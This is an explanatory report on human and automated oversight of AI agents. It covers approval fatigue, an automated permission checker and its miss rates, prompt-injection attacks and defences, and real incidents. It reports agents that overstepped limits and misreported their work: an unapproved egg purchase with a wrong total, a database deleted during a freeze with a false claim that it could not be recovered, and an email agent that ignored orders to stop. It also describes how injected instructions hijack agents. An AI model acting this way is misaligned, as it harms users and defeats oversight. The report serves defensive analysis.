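Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treated when to interrupt users as a question of saving time. They first watched eight people use agents that showed their work only at the end, which seven disliked. When a result was wrong, participants typically searched the record for the mistake, corrected it and had the agent redo everything after it. Checking every step was no better, and one participant said, "I'd rather do it myself."

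If an agent makes a mistake at step 5 of 20, a check at the end means redoing 16 steps, while a check right after step 5 means redoing one. But every check takes time. In one study, a model placed checks where they would minimise the expected total time. Among 48 participants, tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 39 preferred the extra checks.

Checking after an action suits mistakes that the agent can fix by redoing the step. For a purchase, the check has to come before the action, however long it takes.

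Approving a plan interrupts the user once, and there is some evidence from live websites that it helps. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of supervision with 48 people. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but people did not improve as much at stopping the problematic actions that still occurred. In the earlier *Plan-Then-Execute* study, people also usually trusted flawed plans. Approving a plan may therefore do more to start the agent in the right direction than to protect the user later.

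### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the habit of accepting approval prompts without reading them, and it grows with the number of prompts. Much of the data on it comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Its standard setting used to require approval for every command and file change, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*.

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of these prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gave the figure as 97%. Neither account explains how the company counted, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that people became less careful.

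Most of the commands were probably harmless, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that users were careless. Their 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presented for approval is more telling, because it shows they were willing to object to something they had read. Some of those rejections were probably requests for a different approach, and few may have involved any danger.

Many users avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 agent users reported reading prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away. In the system tested in that study, "Always Allow" covers only a specific boundary, whereas in the ordinary version it gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool.

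*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviews 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. One prompt asked to run a program called "setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it allows any code in that file to run.

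Fatigue also makes approvals a poor guide to what people want. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing requests because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. A product that stops asking after 20 quick approvals, treating them as a sign of trust, might be responding only to impatience.

Approval fatigue also affects tools outside programming. Perplexity, whose browser agent shops for people, identifies it as a central weakness, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

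### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To compare people with its automated check, called auto mode, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers did programming work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command.

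The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the automated check and the tester, who was tired, would have stopped only six more commands than the check alone.

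Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's refusal rate stayed flat. This fits approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through prompts faster from the start.

These percentages may not apply to the conference user. Anthropic was testing its own product and has an interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. The testers might have read more carefully if their own files or money had been at risk. They were also judging programming commands, whose effects can be hard even for a specialist to work out, while a request like "Pay $230 with your personal card" is much easier to understand.

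The experiment also compared responses to dangerous commands only. A check that blocked every action would have scored 100% and been useless, so the 89% means little unless we also know what share of harmless actions the check blocks.

Anthropic examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users generally chose their own mode, and if they kept manual approval for riskier work, that would explain part of the difference.

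### How the check decides

Auto mode lets the agent read information and edit files inside the user's project without a check. According to Anthropic, a separate model checks most other actions, using the user's messages and the actions the agent has taken or proposed. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive argument can't sway the check. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, which might include false instructions.

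The decision then goes through up to four steps:

1. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
2. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reasons about the same information before deciding.
3. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block.
4. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the decision returns to the user.

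If the agent is running where it can't ask anyone, the program ends at the fourth step. A similar design would leave a workshop form on a monthly schedule unfinished.

In March, Anthropic tested the check on 10,000 real actions by its own employees. The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones, and the second stage reduced that to 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the share of overeager actions that the check missed, from 6.6% to 17%. Anthropic measured this on 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorised.

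Even if the check rarely blocks harmless actions, most of its blocks can be mistakes. If ten of every 10,000 actions are dangerous, the check would stop about eight of them and also block about 40 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be mistakes. Users can tolerate this because the agent usually finds another way to continue. If every block produced an approval prompt, most prompts would be about harmless actions, and users would again get used to clicking "yes".

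The estimate of missed actions is rougher because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the check missed about nine (17%). The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A check on the conference task could similarly treat "register me" as permission to submit the form, although the end of the request rules that out.

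The design would also have trouble enforcing the $200 limit, because the check would receive the user's rule and the agent's attempt to select the work card, but not the page with the price. It couldn't distinguish $190 from $209. Developers could give the check the page's contents, but then a dishonest page might influence it. When Anthropic gave its check both the agent's messages and the results of its actions, the check also performed worse on the overeager actions.

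An independent test had much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests that were clear about the goal but vague about what the agent could change or how much risk was acceptable. Of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, 81% went ahead, partly because the automated check didn't examine file edits, which made up 36.8% of all the actions that changed something. Among the 160 actions the check did examine, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

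Ji and colleagues attribute the difference from Anthropic's 17% to the kind of work tested. They deliberately made their requests ambiguous, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. But people who direct agents in plain English often leave out details, so the test on ambiguous requests may be at least as relevant to them as Anthropic's figures.

### Checks and fixed limits

In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about agent security, objected to relying on AI to approve an agent's actions. He was mainly concerned about false instructions from outside, and pointed out that an AI check isn't deterministic, so the same input can produce different decisions. He preferred a sandbox because its fixed rules apply however reasonable a request looks.

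Fixed limits on a web agent can include a list of allowed sites and a virtual card with a $200 limit. But someone has to set these limits in advance, and the card would allow a $190 ticket even if it didn't include the lunch the user asked for. A rule that blocks every "Submit" button would suit a request to stop before submitting, but it would get in the way the next time, when the user might want the agent to finish the job.

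By August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, though he noted that it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic's tests against false instructions had gone well, but he wanted more independent confirmation and still favoured keeping harmful tools and private data out of an agent's reach.

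In March, Anthropic said auto mode was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review" when the stakes are high, and arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully. In August it repeated that the check doesn't eliminate risk and advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is sensible, but it works only if people get few enough prompts to stay attentive. The check and the fixed limits can help by handling routine actions.

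### Approval by people who don't program

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The announcement doesn't list the apps, and the published results cover only Claude Code. The side panel of Anthropic's browser extension is now part of Claude Cowork, according to the company's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*. The panel already starts in a similar mode.

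Users can't always tell who is making the decision. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval", sometimes acted without asking, for instance to create an email draft. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's agent mode, which worked in a remote browser, had no permission settings and opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode required approval for the same access. Both products have changed since then.

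The study closest to the conference user's situation is *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Its 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

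One group of users approved every action. For the second group, an automated check either allowed each action or passed it to the user. The third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

| | Approve every action | Automated check | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 on average |
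| Unrequested actions stopped | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Time spent on approvals and rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The check referred all seven unrequested actions to the user every time. The main weakness was that users then approved 46% of them. If the check had blocked every action it referred, it would have stopped all seven, but also three actions that the task required.

Writing rules didn't help, because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and so put off the decision. Seventeen of the 35 people who wrote rules approved at least one unrequested action of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never take. All three groups reported feeling similarly in control, so their sense of control didn't indicate how well each arrangement protected them.

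These participants still refused far more than Anthropic's testers did. The prompts described actions in plain language, including the amount or recipient, and there were at most 18 of them. The day also included seven actions that participants hadn't requested, which gave them more reason to expect something to refuse. Not every approval was a mistake, since the action they approved most often was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome.

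Yan worked alone, and participants spent about 11 minutes on a simulation that couldn't affect their money or accounts. Nobody seems to have tested how non-programmers decide whether to approve an agent's real purchases or messages on live websites, a decision the conference user would face.

Better approval prompts might help users more than additional ones. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers judge requests about email, documents and purchasing. In one scenario, a user had told the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then asked to send the auditor, an approved recipient, a file it had built from the full invoices, and an ordinary prompt showed nothing wrong with the request.

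Each volunteer used one of four displays and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

| What the prompt displayed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
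| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but with 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Real users would also see far fewer unsafe requests and might pay less attention.

For the conference, a prompt of the last kind could read: "You said to use the work card only under $200. This ticket costs $209 with tax." If each decision took 33 seconds, eight such prompts would take more than four minutes, probably longer than filling in the form by hand. It would be worth interrupting the user once, when the agent is about to choose the card.

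## How web pages can give the agent false instructions

Approval prompts and automated checks can catch some of the agent's own mistakes, but the agent may also read text that somebody wrote to mislead it. In a prompt injection, an agent mistakes text in a page, email or file for an instruction from its user. The attacker only needs to put text where the agent will read it, and doesn't need the user's password.

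The model receives the user's request and the current page as one stream of tokens and predicts what should come next. The harness can mark which part came from the website, and developers can train the model to give that part less authority. But the model processes the mark as more input to the same prediction, so it has no certain way to tell which instructions to follow. The agent also can't ignore every instruction on a site, because it has to follow some of them, such as "choose a ticket before continuing".

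In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C compares this with an older attack on databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and a badly written site runs it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the site's own command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text. A language model has no such separation, and David C calls it "inherently confusable". For example, a job applicant could hide text in a CV instructing a recruiter's AI system to approve it.

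Suppose the conference site lets speakers write their own biographies, and one speaker includes a line addressed to AI agents. The speaker could claim that registration has moved to another site, where a copy of the form collects card details, or tell the agent to open the user's email and send something from it. The user may never see the line, because attackers can hide text from people while leaving it readable to software. This could happen even if the organisers are honest. *Prismata* (2026) gives the similar example of a shopper whose agent looks for the best-reviewed bow in an online shop, where an attacker has planted instructions in a review.

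These two lines interfere with the task in different ways. Opening her email adds an action she never asked for. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* calls this control-flow hijacking. In outcome manipulation, the agent keeps to its task but false information changes the result, as when a dishonest seller gets it to buy a counterfeit. Some defences work much better against hijacking than against manipulation.

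### The resignation letter

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which an attack hijacked the company's browser agent. OpenAI had trained an AI model to attack the agent, rewarding the model for successful attacks. The model could test a draft attack on a simulated copy of the agent, read the agent's reasoning, and revise the draft several times.

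In the demonstration, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While doing this, the agent came across the planted email and sent the resignation letter instead of writing the reply.

This was OpenAI's own test, so nobody lost a job. The attacking model could also see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't publish and outside attackers therefore can't use. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and gave the new version to all Atlas users. Even so, the user's request was ordinary and the email would have fooled few people. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says prompt injection may never be ‘solved’ for browser agents* points out that attackers who once had to persuade a person can now try to command an agent that can already act.

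### When an attack can do harm

An attacker can do the most when an agent reads text that outsiders can write, has access to private data, and can send or change something. Stealing data requires all three, but the resignation letter attack required only untrusted text and the ability to send an email.

| What the agent is doing | Private data it can reach | What it can send or change | Worst likely result |
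|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing hotel prices while logged out | Almost none | Very little | A bad recommendation |
| Filling in the conference form in a new browser profile | Her name, email address and perhaps one saved card | Her registration | The wrong ticket, or her details on a false form |
| Filling in the form in her everyday browser | Anything in the accounts she is logged in to | Messages, orders and files in those accounts | Stolen data, or messages and purchases in her name |

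It is hard to stop an agent from sending out any data at all, because a web address can contain private data. The agent may pass that data to whoever runs the site just by opening the link.

Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, a rule called the same-origin policy. An agent that can read both sites may carry data between them. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), University of Washington researchers tested seven browsers with agents in early 2026 and found that in four of them, a prompt injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites.

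David C recommends that while a model is processing text from some party, it should have no more power than that party would get. An agent could not send messages or open private files while reading emails from strangers. The rule is sound, but it would prevent an email agent from doing much of what people want it to do.

### Why the user may notice nothing

The conference form could have the right name, meal and card even if the agent had also sent something from the user's email. The agent might mention only the form in its closing message. The trace would probably include the extra action, but people miss a lot in long traces.

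*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition that tested this kind of concealed attack. In most of the competition's 41 scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final message gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the user asked the agent to check for urgent emails. The agent marked a message about a critical deadline as read and left it out of the summary, so the user would have seen a normal summary and missed the deadline.

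The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old. Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because participants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, whereas a real attacker would have to guess.

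But attackers can reuse successful attacks. The few that worked against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked 44% to 81% of the time against the other models. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the scenarios, so an attacker may not need a new idea for every website.

### Training models to resist

Developers can train a model on known attacks to keep to the user's request, and this has helped a great deal. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that in its own tests of browser agents with no other safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.7% against Opus 5. A more capable model isn't always more resistant, though. The rate was 29.7% for the more powerful Mythos 5 and 0.93% for the smaller Sonnet 5.

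An attacker who fails can also try again. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table's last column applies the pass@k formula, which assumes independent attempts, to the single-attempt rate.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts | Expected within 15 if independent |
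|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

The measured figures are lower than the formula predicts, probably because no attempt works in some scenarios, while attacks succeed easily in others. Repeated attempts still made the attacker six to 11 times as likely to succeed. With an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attack success rate on tasks that involved operating a screen rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

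### Screening pages, actions and sites

A separate model can screen each page for signs of attack before the agent acts on it. Screening is difficult because an attacker can reword a malicious instruction in endless ways. It can also stop the agent on harmless pages. *WARD* (2026) found that many screening models flag tutorials and support pages because they are full of instructions, as a conference's "how to register" page would be.

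An automated check that compares each action with the user's request could reasonably block an email to a stranger during a registration. But *Harness Matters* (2026) points out that many harmful steps look like ordinary clicks or form entries, so it recommends using action checks as a fallback behind earlier defences. For example, clicking "Continue" looks the same whether the form belongs to the organisers or to a thief, so a check that never sees the page has little evidence for identifying a fake form.

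Limiting which sites and data the agent can use reduces the damage if the other defences fail. An agent that can open only the registration site can't read the user's email, even if a biography contains an instruction to do so. According to *SPIDES* (2026), however, a defence that controls which sites exchange data doesn't detect when hostile text influences an allowed request. A false line could still lead the agent to choose the most expensive ticket on the permitted site.

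Another approach is to hide untrusted text from the agent. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) replaces reviews, comments and similar text with labelled placeholders, so the agent can tell that a review exists without reading it. No attack succeeded in the tests, and the agents kept most of their ability with moderate overhead. The method depends on knowing which parts of a page outsiders wrote, which is easier on a few familiar sites than across the whole web. *Prismata* warns that attackers may be able to manipulate the process of sorting trusted parts of a page from untrusted ones.

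### Fixing the plan before reading the page

With most of these defences, one model still reads the page and chooses the next action. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, separates the two jobs. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and a description of the available tools, but no pages or emails. It writes a program for the whole task.
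2. A second model reads the untrusted text and returns what the program asks for, such as a price. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks which values came from untrusted text, and checks them against security rules before each tool call.

The seven-line program that filled in the conference form could be such a plan if the model wrote it before seeing the site. An instruction in a biography to send an email would then have no effect, because no line of the program sends one. This protection works even if the model doesn't recognise the attack.

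CaMeL does little against a false price. If the second model reads $190 when the real total is $209, the program selects the work card, as planned for the lower price. Hostile text can still change the values in a CaMeL program and influence which of its existing branches runs, although the security rules can block some of the results, such as sending private data to an unauthorised recipient.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* applies the idea to websites with a system called Baya. In a security test, no attacks succeeded against Baya, compared with 16.2% against an agent that had the same website tools but chose its steps as it went, and 25.5% against an agent that used only a browser. Baya also completed 77.8% of ordinary tasks, while the other two completed 66.7% and 55.1%. However, the researchers prepared the tools for each site by hand, which is unlikely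 to happen for a small conference's website. Baya also can't do a task like "find the email from my boss and do what it says", because the steps are in the email.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL for agents that click on a screen. The plan has to handle pop-ups and error messages that the planning model can't see, so plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches. On 109 tasks that an unprotected agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed, the protected version completed 28% on the first try and 57% within five. The paper also shows that a hostile page could steer the agent into a harmful branch already in the plan.

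Dividing the work among several agents can also let false instructions through. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinating agent included it in the summary, and the messaging agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so it sent the summary to an outsider as well as the colleague. Keeping instructions and data separate between agents prevented this. In a wider test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the added separation.

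### How Chrome combines its defences

Google uses several of these methods together. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains the design that Google published before it released auto browse. Suppose a speaker's biography tells the agent to open the user's webmail and send her contacts to a stranger. Each layer gives Chrome another chance to stop it:

| Layer | What it could do here | What it leaves open |
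|---|---|---|
| Training, and marking the page's text as untrusted | The main model ignores the line | Parker calls this model "inherently vulnerable" because it reads web content |
| A classifier that checks every page | It flags the biography and blocks actions based on it | Some hostile text gets past it |
| Limits on sites | Webmail has nothing to do with registering, so Chrome doesn't open it | Everything on the registration site |
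| User Alignment Critic, a second model | It vetoes opening webmail because the user didn't ask for that | It sees a description of the action but not the page, so a plausible wrong click may pass |
| Confirmation by the user | Chrome asks before the agent sends a message | She may approve without reading |

The site limits also keep advertisements and other embedded content from unrelated sites out of the agent's input. If the main model generates a web address itself, Chrome checks that the address is already publicly known, which makes it harder to hide private data in a link. The User Alignment Critic and the software that sets the limits never receive the page's raw text. Google based this separation partly on CaMeL, but Chrome's main model still reads the page as it selects its next action.

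Now suppose someone has written in the biography that standard tickets have sold out and the agent should choose a more expensive one. The site limits don't help, because the agent stays on the permitted site. The second model may not detect a problem, because choosing a ticket is part of the task. That leaves the main model's judgement, the page classifier, and the user's check of the form. The layers therefore work best against actions that have little to do with her request.

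Google admitted that the first version was simpler than the full design, with one list of sites where the agent could both read and act and no separate list of sites it could only read. Parker gives no figure for how many attacks get through all the layers, but Google runs automated attacks on its own system and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

### The Trajectory Labs test

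An outside test from July 2026 does give such figures, but for different products. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex while they used a browser and other tools. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, for 720 attempts per model and setting. In real use, a successful attack could have led to financial fraud or the theft of data or passwords.

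| Models and program | Attacks that succeeded with automated checks | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0% | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 5.83% | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as evidence for auto mode, its automated check, but the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. If the 0.09% average covers the same three models, about two of 2,160 attempts succeeded, which left the check very little to improve. OpenAI's check made a bigger difference, stopping more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked.

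The zeros are weaker evidence than 720 attempts would normally provide, because the ten runs of each scenario are much alike. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be strong evidence that the true rate is below about 0.4%. If the ten runs of each scenario are counted as a single test, there are only 72 tests, which is enough to rule out only rates above about 4%.

Anthropic paid for the test, chose the comparison and published the result. Trajectory Labs withheld the scenarios from Anthropic. It had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so none were tailored to the models tested. This made the comparison more even, but a determined attacker would adapt the attacks to the current model. OpenAI had released a new version of its check by the time Anthropic published the figures, and both companies have since released newer models.

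The main limitation for the conference user is that Trajectory Labs connected both programs to Chrome with its own software, so it didn't test the safeguards in the companies' browser extensions, which she would probably use. Those safeguards might stop more attacks, but a successful attacker would have more to steal from an everyday browser logged in to many accounts.

### Whether the problem can be solved

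In December 2025 OpenAI wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to scams aimed at people. David C argued the same month that developers may never be able to prevent it the way they can prevent SQL injection, and should limit the harm it can do. In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, a security researcher suggested to Nolan (2025) that an attack on an AI browser is "a feature, not a bug" of the technology.

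Seven months later, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against Opus 5's browser agent in 129 scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on. The result is impressive, but it doesn't refute OpenAI or the NCSC. A correctly written database query blocks every SQL injection through that query, whereas a trained model offers only a low failure rate, and only on the kinds of attack that somebody has tested. If 100,000 agents read the same hostile review and 0.2% obeyed it, the attack would still succeed against 200 of them.

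The products did worse in other tests in the summer of 2026. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got all six AI browsing tools it tested to leak sensitive data, and that most of the companies hadn't fixed the problem by the time the article was published. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised AI agents in different ways within ten days in July, and that Claude for Chrome was among the targets.

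Criminals are also using malicious websites to target coding agents. The security company Zscaler found two active campaigns, according to Hyrax's *Prompt Injection Is Architectural. Your Model Can't Save You* (2026). When Zscaler tested 26 models, four made payments to accounts the attackers controlled. Because these payments happened in tests, they don't show how many people have lost money.

OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it doesn't need, to read confirmation requests carefully, and to avoid broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". The conference request is narrow, which makes it harder for an attacker to misdirect the agent and easier for a check to detect an unrelated action. The user can reduce the risk further by opening the organisers' registration page herself before the agent starts. If the agent later asks her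 to approve a payment on a site with a different address, she should find out why the address differs before agreeing.

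## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and who pays for them

Some mistakes will get past the user, the automated check and the website's own safeguards. The harm they do depends largely on how easily the user can reverse them. If the agent selects chicken on a form it hasn't submitted, she can correct it with a click. If it emails the organisers that she isn't coming, she can send a correction, but they may already have given her place away. An action is irreversible if the user cannot fully undo its effects.

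| Action | What it takes to undo it | In the conference task |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a page | Nothing to undo, though the AI company may now have a copy of its contents | Reading the notes, finding the form, checking the price |
| Saving a draft | Editing or deleting it | Entering her name, the meal and the card |
| Placing an order that the seller lets her cancel | Noticing in time, and perhaps paying a fee | Submitting the form, if the organisers give refunds |
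| Sending a message | She can correct it but can't make anyone unread it | Emailing the organisers about her ticket |
| Deleting the only copy of something | Impossible | Deleting her notes after completing the form |

Her instruction to stop before submitting keeps everything she asked for in the first two rows. The last two rows give examples of what an overeager agent might do. Submitting the form belongs in the third row only if the organisers give refunds. The button looks the same either way, so an agent would have to read the refund policy to know how serious the click is.

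Repetition also makes an action harder to undo. Returning one archived email to the inbox takes a moment, but after an agent has archived several hundred, the user has to work out which messages were already in her archive. Delay can also make a mistake harder to undo. Gmail, for example, permanently deletes messages after 30 days in the trash.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In February 2025 the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered", as he recounts in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025). Operator needed him to log in to grocery delivery services so it could search them, and he did so without thinking about the credit cards saved in those accounts.

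Operator found eggs for $5.99 on a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler told the agent it could add more eggs to check the final price. It switched to Instacart instead, and he walked away from the computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase.

Operator bought a dozen eggs for $13.19. A tip and charges for delivery, priority, service and a bag brought the total to $31.43. Operator reported the purchase only afterwards. It gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout screen obscured some of the fees. The eggs arrived, and Fowler's column doesn't mention a refund.

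OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase. The company told Fowler that the agent had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards, and promised stricter confirmation requirements. ChatGPT's later agent mode had the same rule, and OpenAI also trained it to refuse bank transfers, according to AARP. Training makes an unapproved purchase less likely, but an agent with a saved card can still make one.

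### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit's agent builds software from requests in plain English, and the company advertises it to people who can't program. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was using it to build an application. He had put the project under a freeze, so the agent was not supposed to change anything without his permission.

The agent deleted the project's live database anyway. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent could reach this data because Replit didn't yet automatically separate the live database from the development database.

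Lemkin seems to have suspected the loss himself, because he posted an angry message about what would follow if Replit had deleted his database since his last session. When he questioned the agent, it admitted running commands without permission and told him he couldn't restore the data.

The agent's claim was false. Replit has a rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, and Lemkin got the data back when he tried it, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide already said a rollback reverses database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the claim if he had known what he later learned.

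Replit's chief executive called the deletion unacceptable and offered Lemkin a refund (SFist, 2025). The company also separated development databases from live ones, improved rollback and began work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. That mode would address Lemkin's complaint on 20 July that he had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent broke another freeze seconds after he complained.

Lemkin also said he had told the agent 11 times in capital letters not to do something. The Register reports that remark after describing a different fault, in which the agent filled a database with 4,000 records of fictional people.

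### An inbox and three orders to stop

OpenClaw is a free AI agent that people run on their own computers and can direct from a messaging app. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, was using it to sort her email. It had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks, so she gave it access to her real one. She asked it to "suggest what you would archive or delete" and added, "don't action until I tell you to."

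Willison (2026) reproduced Yue's posts and described a screenshot of her conversation with the agent. The agent began running commands to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its list of messages to keep. Yue saw the commands on her phone and asked at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it carried on. She had to run to the computer and shut down the agent's processes.

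Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the harness replaces the earlier part with a summary. Her inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the summary left out her instruction to wait, so the agent kept working without the most important limit on its task. The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, but that inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it couldn't have revealed the problem.

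Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files. Afterwards the agent wrote that it had broken her rule and would get approval in future. It also reported that it had trashed and archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Trashed messages are usually recoverable for a while, so Yue may have lost mostly time rather than emails, but none of these accounts reports how many she recovered.

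### Which remedy would have changed which incident

All three people had told the agent enough. Fowler asked only for a search, Lemkin had declared a freeze, and Yue had told the agent to wait. But only the model's obedience enforced those limits. Several remedies work even when the model disobeys:

| Remedy | The eggs | The database | The inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can change only a draft or a copy | A full cart, and no order | Damage to test data only | A list of suggestions, as Yue asked |
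| Delay before an action takes effect | Time to cancel, if Operator had announced the order | Time to object, if Lemkin had checked the project | Time to reach the computer |
| Backup | No help | Restored the data | The trash folder may have served as one |
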